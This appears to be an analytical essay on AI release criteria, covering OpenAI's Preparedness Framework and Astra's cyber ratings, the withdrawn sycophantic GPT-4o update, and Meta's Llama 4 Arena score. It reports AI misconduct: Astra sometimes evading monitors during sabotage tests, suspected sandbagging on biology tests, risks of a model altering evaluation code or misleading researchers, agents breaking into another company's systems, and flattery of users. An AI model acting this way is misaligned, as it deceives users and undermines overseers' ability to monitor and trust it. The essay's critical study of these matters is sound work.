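Each covered model first goes through automated tests. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test beforehand, a score suggesting the model may have the capability being tested. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold, decide it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a trial by outside experts. A high score doesn't settle the rating, because the group also weighs the quality of the tests and other evidence.

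If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could cause severe harm, how well each protection works and what risk remains. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes.

The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group. OpenAI states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse a decision, but a release doesn't need its approval in advance.

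This gives each decision at OpenAI a clear owner, as a good release criterion should, but it offers little protection against an owner who wants to launch.

### When a competitor is less careful

OpenAI says it may lower the level of safeguards it requires if another developer releases, or even develops, a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" the facts about the competitor. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

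OpenAI's clause is easier to defend than Anthropic's current rule about competitors. Anthropic has a duty to delay only when it has clear evidence about its rivals, whereas OpenAI's requirements stay in force unless it has such evidence. Uncertainty about rivals therefore counts against relaxing OpenAI's requirements. The public acknowledgement also gives outsiders a claim to check.

Whether the reasoning behind the clause holds depends on how capable OpenAI's model is compared with a competitor's. Suppose a rival lets anyone download a model that is good at hacking and has no effective safeguards. If OpenAI's model is no better, OpenAI's restrictions prevent little harm, because a criminal whom OpenAI blocks can use the rival's model instead. But if OpenAI's model is much better, relaxing its restrictions gives the criminal abilities the rival's model lacks. Two models can both be rated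 High and still differ greatly in ability, so the competitor's rating alone can't justify relaxing restrictions.

The last condition is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI can easily be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards, so the effective limit is OpenAI's own judgment about overall risk, which it makes after the rival has already raised that risk.

A rival's careless release could also influence a decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it already considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, and this assessment doesn't carry the clause's duty of public acknowledgement. OpenAI's announcements about Astra did not invoke the clause.

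### High ratings without proof

OpenAI has sometimes rated a model High because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

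This is the right way to handle a rule-out evaluation, for the reasons given in the case of Claude Opus 4, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't require it. OpenAI describes the practice in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under Californian and European law. There it writes that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That describes past conduct, so future leadership could act differently without breaking a rule.

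The Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller disasters, defined as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its top two tiers for cyberattacks repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. It adds two risks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation. The second restores part of what OpenAI had dropped when it removed persuasion. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release.

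The rating of GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute about which safeguards High requires. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour that the framework requires for High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

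The framework's text fits the complaint better than it fits OpenAI's reading. It requires safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) before large-scale internal deployment of a High cyber model, and that requirement doesn't mention long-range autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI explains the danger. OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't act for long by itself is less likely to slip past its monitors. But a company that finds an ambiguity in its own rule while releasing a model has an obvious interest in the lenient reading. OpenAI should have settled the wording before it had a model the rule applied to.

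OpenAI extended the cyber safeguards from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to the website AI Productivity. High ratings had become routine by the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* treats all three models (Sol, Terra and Luna) as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none as High in self-improvement.

### Four weeks in August

Astra was the first test of the Critical rules. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that the model has Critical cyber capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access.

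Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that OpenAI may be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing the release of one of its models over cyber concerns. It also quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

OpenAI had paused other work shortly before, because in July its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards high-scoring behaviour) for the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy. By that date, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a "significant number" of tasks and OpenAI's largest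 planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold.

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the Critical rating four days later. The company was still holding back some smaller experiments. Release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

Under its framework, OpenAI had to "halt further development", but it did not do so completely. Its best defence is that the halt applies only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that each task had to meet new requirements before continuing. This is a fair reading of a loosely written rule. But OpenAI was writing the requirements while it waited to restart the work, and the framework contained no earlier standard to compare them with. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI based the requirements on what a Critical model needs or on what its own systems could provide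 by the end of August.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing power that work uses. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the activity.

### The evidence for Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated tests, trials under expert supervision and an outside assessment by Irregular, a security company. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* collects several of the reported percentages, which come from a version of the model without the public product's safeguards.

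| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine, into attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, internal version | The same for 20 more recently disclosed flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Build working attacks from 869 known flaws | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | Find flaws in large JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 79.1% |
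| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, at the first attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 targets inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (run by Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least informative. OpenAI suspects contamination, meaning that some of the flaws were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from the following year, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built the second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored much lower on it, though harder tasks or stricter scoring may explain some of the drop, since Sol's score fell too. Astra also found and exploited two zero-days during this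 test, which it can't have memorised.

The supervised trials come closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. Its experts watched for safety and checked the results, but weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the defences in the public one, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate trial on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to find new flaws and gain full control from an ordinary user account.

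These results are alarming, but they don't quite meet the threshold as written. Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI's own trials succeeded against one browser and one operating system. Irregular found zero-days affecting browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. OpenAI could have used these gaps to justify a High rating, and it deserves credit for choosing the stricter one. Preparing the safeguards first made that choice easier, because by 1 September a Critical rating no longer prevented a launch.

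### Astra's ratings in biology and self-improvement

Astra's biology rating shows how much can depend on how a tester counts refusals. One test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that is hard to learn from publications, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly (63.33%) but declined to answer many of the others. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper bound, the score rose to 54 out of 60 (90%), which is above the threshold.

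With this adjustment, Astra passed the threshold on three of four tests for High, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. Two of those three tests may be saturated, and OpenAI is considering retiring them.

To check whether Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design and prediction. Three were new and drew on unpublished experiments, which keeps the answers out of the training data. In one, the model had to predict how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals. Astra's best score was 0.45, against a threshold of 0.75. It also fell short on the other three tests.

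OpenAI calls the new thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The new tests and thresholds did not change Astra's rating, because OpenAI also ran the two tests it was retiring and Astra fell short on both. Without that check, introducing them alongside the model they rate would normally be a reason for suspicion. One of the retired tests had a flaw that other tests could share. It asked the model to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target without telling it how many there were, but some earlier checkpoints inferred that there was only one from a label in the test's software containing "single_true".

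To test self-improvement, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05% (32 of 41). OpenAI put this below its indicative threshold and rated the model below High in this category.

### Release with conditions

Before Astra's release, the Safety Advisory Group received an internal Safeguards Report and made a recommendation. Leadership then determined that the protections were sufficient for a public launch. OpenAI has published only a summary of the report, which leaves out details that could help attackers.

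The main condition was that most users wouldn't get the abilities that led to the rating. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the launch version was limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and blocked users from creating exploits. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access for advanced cyber work and planned to extend this to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. Even the ordinary version went first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days.

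OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why refusals alone aren't enough to justify releasing a model rated Critical. Separate classifiers also screen the conversation, and OpenAI can ban accounts.

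Monitoring, another barrier, has weakened. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to sabotage a task. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told Astra to evade monitoring.

OpenAI warned that these safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

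### GPT-6.2 Astra and the unfinished rewrite

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model rated High for self-improvement. The system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, also rates the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol received the same ratings except in self-improvement, where it was below High.

OpenAI based the new rating on the same five tests it had used for GPT-6 Astra. One is the set of research bugs. In another, the model has to write a small program that runs faster on OpenAI's own chips. A third, NanoGPT, measures the fraction of training time the model can save on a small language model. The best human solution saves 72.38%, which would cut an hour of training to less than 17 minutes. In the fourth, the model has to improve an existing language model through further training, with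 limited time and computing power. The last consists of machine learning competitions.

Mowshowitz calls the gain on NanoGPT a "huge jump". He doubts that the five tests give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff learn from using the model. Using both seems right for a High rating, because High is defined by the model's effect on researchers' work, and all five tests are much narrower than a research job. But outsiders can't examine the staff's experience with the model, which was also a problem with Anthropic's staff surveys.

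The biology rating is less certain. Scores on OpenAI's own tests for High were slightly lower than before, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed on purpose. The evidence doesn't establish this, but under the framework, OpenAI should respond to deliberate underperformance by finding a way to overcome it or by using a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

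The self-improvement rating also matters for the tests themselves. OpenAI warns that a model doing research could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about its experiments. Research compromised in this way could pass review and weaken the safety measures for later models. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and tighter containment of internal training and testing. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting the rating, but doesn't expect these steps to be enough "if it mattered most".

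In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. It announced the change only on 18 August, after it had concluded that Astra might already have reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, notes that most of the framework dated from December 2023. The company promised to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and to involve outside organisations. Two weeks after the announcement, it rated Astra under the existing definition, and in November it was still using the High and Critical levels.

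The framework most urgently needs a published standard for Critical safeguards, because OpenAI has now released models at that level without publishing one first. The cyber scale also needs a level above Critical. Mowshowitz suggests adding one because GPT-6.2 Astra seems moderately more capable than its predecessor but received the same rating. Without a higher level, even a large advance in hacking ability would no longer cross a threshold.

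## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests and was withdrawn

On 25 April 2025, ten days after dropping persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged their impulsive plans. AI researchers call this tendency to tell people what they want to hear "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's explanation of the failure, describes a review process in which the only clear warning came from people who had no formal power to stop the launch.

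### The checks before launch

OpenAI had been updating GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Each major update combined many small changes that engineers had tested separately, and the combined model then went through four kinds of checks.

| Check | What it covered | Did OpenAI describe it as blocking? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | No | Generally good |
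| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | No | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | No failure reported |
| Small A/B tests | A few users try the new version while OpenAI tracks their ratings, preferences and usage | No | Users liked it |

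OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said they should not be sycophantic. But OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, so breaking this rule could not delay a release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with such different goals from the ones it wanted.

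*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) points out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too. It might not have caught the April update, though, because early sycophancy tests mostly checked whether a model echoed the user's opinions, and this model also praised bad plans. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

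### A reward for being liked

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates the model's replies using several reward signals, and the model learns to give replies that score highly on their weighted total. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the primary signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

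Each change had looked beneficial by itself. To see how that can happen, suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives the honest reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If feedback makes up a quarter of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.675. If another change raises feedback's share to half, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, even though testing either change alone would have shown no problem.

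The A/B test couldn't catch the problem because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will probably get more of them from test users too, and the count doesn't distinguish better answers from flattery. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Testing with more users would not have fixed the flaw, and would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

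OpenAI then selected for approval a second time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers created many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and tested those on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Daily return had become an important measure for the team.

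Later research suggests that users are poor judges of sycophancy. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, of eleven models including GPT-4o. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single sycophantic exchange reduced participants' willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28%, yet they consistently preferred the sycophantic models. A user who has just been told they were right in a quarrel has no reason to press thumbs-down, and the other person in the quarrel can't rate the response.

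Even people who like flattery can find it irritating by the twentieth reply, which may partly explain why so many complained about HH. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained online also weren't a random sample of users. A longer A/B test might have picked up the irritation, but it would still have missed harm to people who went on enjoying the flattery.

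### The decision to launch

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to launch because the test users had liked the model, and later said this was "the wrong call". On the day OpenAI published its account, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks.

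Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never made it into the formal test results. That would also be a failure, because a specific complaint would have been treated as little more than a feeling.

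Outsiders can't settle the matter. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) still raised the questions of who had authorised the release and what score the update had needed. OpenAI had not disclosed which benchmarks it used to decide when to release a model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This is quick but affects behaviour less than further training. On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users, with paying subscribers to follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

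OpenAI went back to an update from late March known as GG, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the update's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form of the same fault.

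OpenAI promised to treat concerns about a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to doing so on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It was also adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and planned to let volunteers try some models before launch.

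These promises address the failure directly, and blocking launches over qualitative signals is a strong public commitment for a company to make. But the promises leave out most of what makes a criterion enforceable. OpenAI didn't set a threshold for sycophancy, name anyone who could block a launch, or explain how serious a tester's doubt had to be. Georgetown Law also noted that OpenAI hadn't published technical details of its fixes or arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

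### Sycophancy scores after the rollback

That August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on a fixed set of realistic conversations. Lower scores are better, and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. In early tests of the fast version on real traffic, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

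That is a large improvement, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't say whether the same grader produced both the reward and the reported results. If it did, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader detects, much as GPT-4o had learned what users like. The results from real traffic make it unlikely that GPT-5 had merely learned the test conversations, but they don't measure what the grader misses. OpenAI also didn't say what score would have led it to block the release.

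In the same system card, OpenAI admitted that it was still working out how to measure emotional dependency and mental distress. It built tests for both after the launch and ran them on the August model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in October, gives the results. The August model's replies complied with OpenAI's policies only 27.3% of the time in difficult conversations where the user showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and 50.7% of the time on unhealthy emotional reliance. An update on 3 October raised these figures to 92.6% and 97.6%.

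OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores partly reflect the choice of questions. The later gains may also overstate the improvement, because almost any change looks good on questions chosen for the old model's failures. Even so, GPT-5 had launched with a much better sycophancy score but a serious weakness in a closely related area that nobody had measured.

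From November, both tests were part of OpenAI's standard review before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant, a "more conversational" model, did slightly worse on both than the October version, though better than the August one. OpenAI released it anyway, which may have been reasonable for such small declines. But if every release is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the model can get much worse over time without ever failing the tests. The commercial pressure had also returned. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

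The GPT-5.1 addendum contains no sycophancy score. The safety sections of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) don't contain one either, and instead cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI now tests these areas by simulating users who react to the model's replies over a long conversation, a clear improvement on fixed prompts. But these tests can't replace a sycophancy test, because a user who wants praise for a bad business plan isn't in distress.

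The August 2026 release also repeated the conflict of April 2025 in a new form. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users, and released it. Counting bad replies is much better than counting thumbs-ups, but conversations like the simulated ones are rare among real users. OpenAI once estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven of them. With so few, even a doubling of harmful replies could go unnoticed. OpenAI promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed.

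### What outside tests found

In most independent tests, the newer models were safer. In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, but couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports further improvements. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 had improved, and the research lab Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged delusions and dependence less. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and faces at least 13 lawsuits after reports that linked long conversations with the model to suicides and other deaths, although the reports don't establish that the model caused them.

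The evidence on everyday flattery is weaker. The eleven models in the *Science* study, which included GPT-5, sided on average with 51% of the people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong, but The Decoder doesn't give GPT-5's own figure. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, then claimed the opposite in a new conversation. ChatGPT qualified both claims, but it opened its first reply with "I agree with part of that" and its second with "Broadly, yes". One informal trial proves little, but it illustrates a kind of agreement that a simple test could miss.

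Existing tests may be missing sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), recent models scored at or near 0% on an older sycophancy test that checks whether a model mirrors opinions, backs down when challenged or accepts false premises. In the same paper, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with the poster's framing in five of ten posts by people judged to be in the wrong. Ten posts is a very small sample, but a developer that relied on the older test alone could conclude that the problem had gone. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) relays a further concern, that researchers usually leave the scoring to an automated judge without checking whether people would call the same replies sycophantic.

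### Whether testers should have a veto

The best argument for letting testers block a launch is that they can notice faults that nobody has written a test for. Listening to them in April 2025 would also have done little harm, since users would only have kept the existing version for a few more weeks. Instead, the faulty update went out in a product with 500 million weekly users.

The objection that such a veto is arbitrary has some merit, because "slightly off" isn't a standard that engineers can meet, and two testers may disagree about what it means. The case is also famous because the testers turned out to be right, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often testers had doubts about updates that caused no trouble. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 18 good ones, so more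 than two thirds of their vetoes would be mistaken.

Testers' standards can also drift, because people who compare each version with the previous one may not notice how much the model has changed over time. The Model Behavior team had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, and GG reached the public even though it flattered users.

A temporary veto would address most of these objections. A tester who objected would have to describe the fault and supply examples, and the launch would wait while someone turned the complaint into a test. In a simple test of HH, staff could have given both versions the same bad business plans and asked people who hadn't written the plans to judge the replies without knowing which version produced them. If the test found nothing, the update could go ahead. To launch without running the test, the company would need a named executive to overrule the tester in writing.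 Mistaken complaints would then delay an update by days rather than cancel it.

Testers should also be able to block a model that has passed its tests, but not to approve one that has failed. Otherwise a team under pressure to launch could use human judgment to excuse a bad score. OpenAI's promise meets this condition, since it concerns only blocking. The company later withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour, but the warning came from internal tests, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch when the scores are good and only the testers object.

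## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and the choice of the best-scoring version

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised it with a score from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The score came from a different version of the model than the one Meta released.

### From votes to a rating

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets side-by-side answers from two unnamed models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one model, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't sway the result.

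Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The operators instead use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single number for its strength and finds the numbers that best fit all the votes. If two models have scores *R*_A and *R*_B, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a head-to-head vote. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as they have opponents in common and voters keep asking for roughly the same things.

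Chatbot Arena's operators have no say in whether a company releases a model, but their ranking matters a lot to the companies. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) says that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Developers can also test unreleased models on the site under code names. LMArena, as the operators then called themselves, said this helps developers learn "what to release publicly". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer often finishes training with several candidates that do well on different tests, and a clear lead in the ranking can settle which one ships. The ranking then works as a quality criterion with no fixed threshold, since a candidate only has to beat the others.

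### The two versions of Maverick

In its launch text, which Willison reproduces, Meta credited Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is the chess rating system the site used at first.) That score put the experimental version in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Testers soon noticed that the version on Chatbot Arena wasn't the one Meta had released. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had optimised the Arena version for "conversationality". LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then added the released version. It came 32nd, according to a social media post of 11 April quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain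 Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

A Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4's benchmark scores, Neowin reports. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences.

Meta's launch text did call the version experimental. But it quoted the score in a sentence about Maverick's "best-in-class performance to cost ratio", even though users had no access to the experimental version and so couldn't get that performance at that cost.

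### Private tests and unequal exposure

Three weeks later, Singh and colleagues showed how much private testing had taken place. They analysed about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The public records left out private tests, so they also collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, asking the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

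Asking a model who made it is a rough method. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems claimed to be ChatGPT, and a few of the Meta attributions rest on only one or two replies. Still, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* didn't dispute the count. It argued that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting, and that LMArena's policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear.

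Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study because one of those models seemed to appear there too rarely. LMArena replied that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the battles that Singh and colleagues sampled, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. These peaks exaggerate the gap somewhat, because each comes from the best day in a series of samples of only 100 to 200 battles. The totals are more reliable, with OpenAI receiving an estimated 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

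LMArena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. That is a fair reason, but the extra exposure also benefits developers, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt sent to it. A company whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles.

To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of an older Llama model.

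| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. LMArena correctly objects that no humans voted in this experiment, so it can't establish a gain on the real leaderboard. ArenaHard scores normally correlate closely with the leaderboard (98.6%), but the correlation may weaken once a developer trains on similar prompts. The experiment does show that a model can get much better at Arena-style questions without improving in general knowledge.

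### Luck in the best of 27

A developer can gain points just by testing many variants and publishing the best score. If Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, their measured scores would still have differed, because each score depends on a limited number of votes. The typical error in a score, called the standard error, is about 347/√*n* points for evenly matched models after *n* votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

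A single score has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors too high. Among 27 independent scores, the chance that at least one is that high is 1 − 0.977^27, or about 47%. On average, the highest of the 27 is 2.0 standard errors above the true value.

| Votes per variant | Standard error | Average overstatement of the best score | Win rate it implies against an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
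| 1,000 | 11.0 points | 22 points | 53.2% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 points | 13 points | 51.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points | 51.0% |

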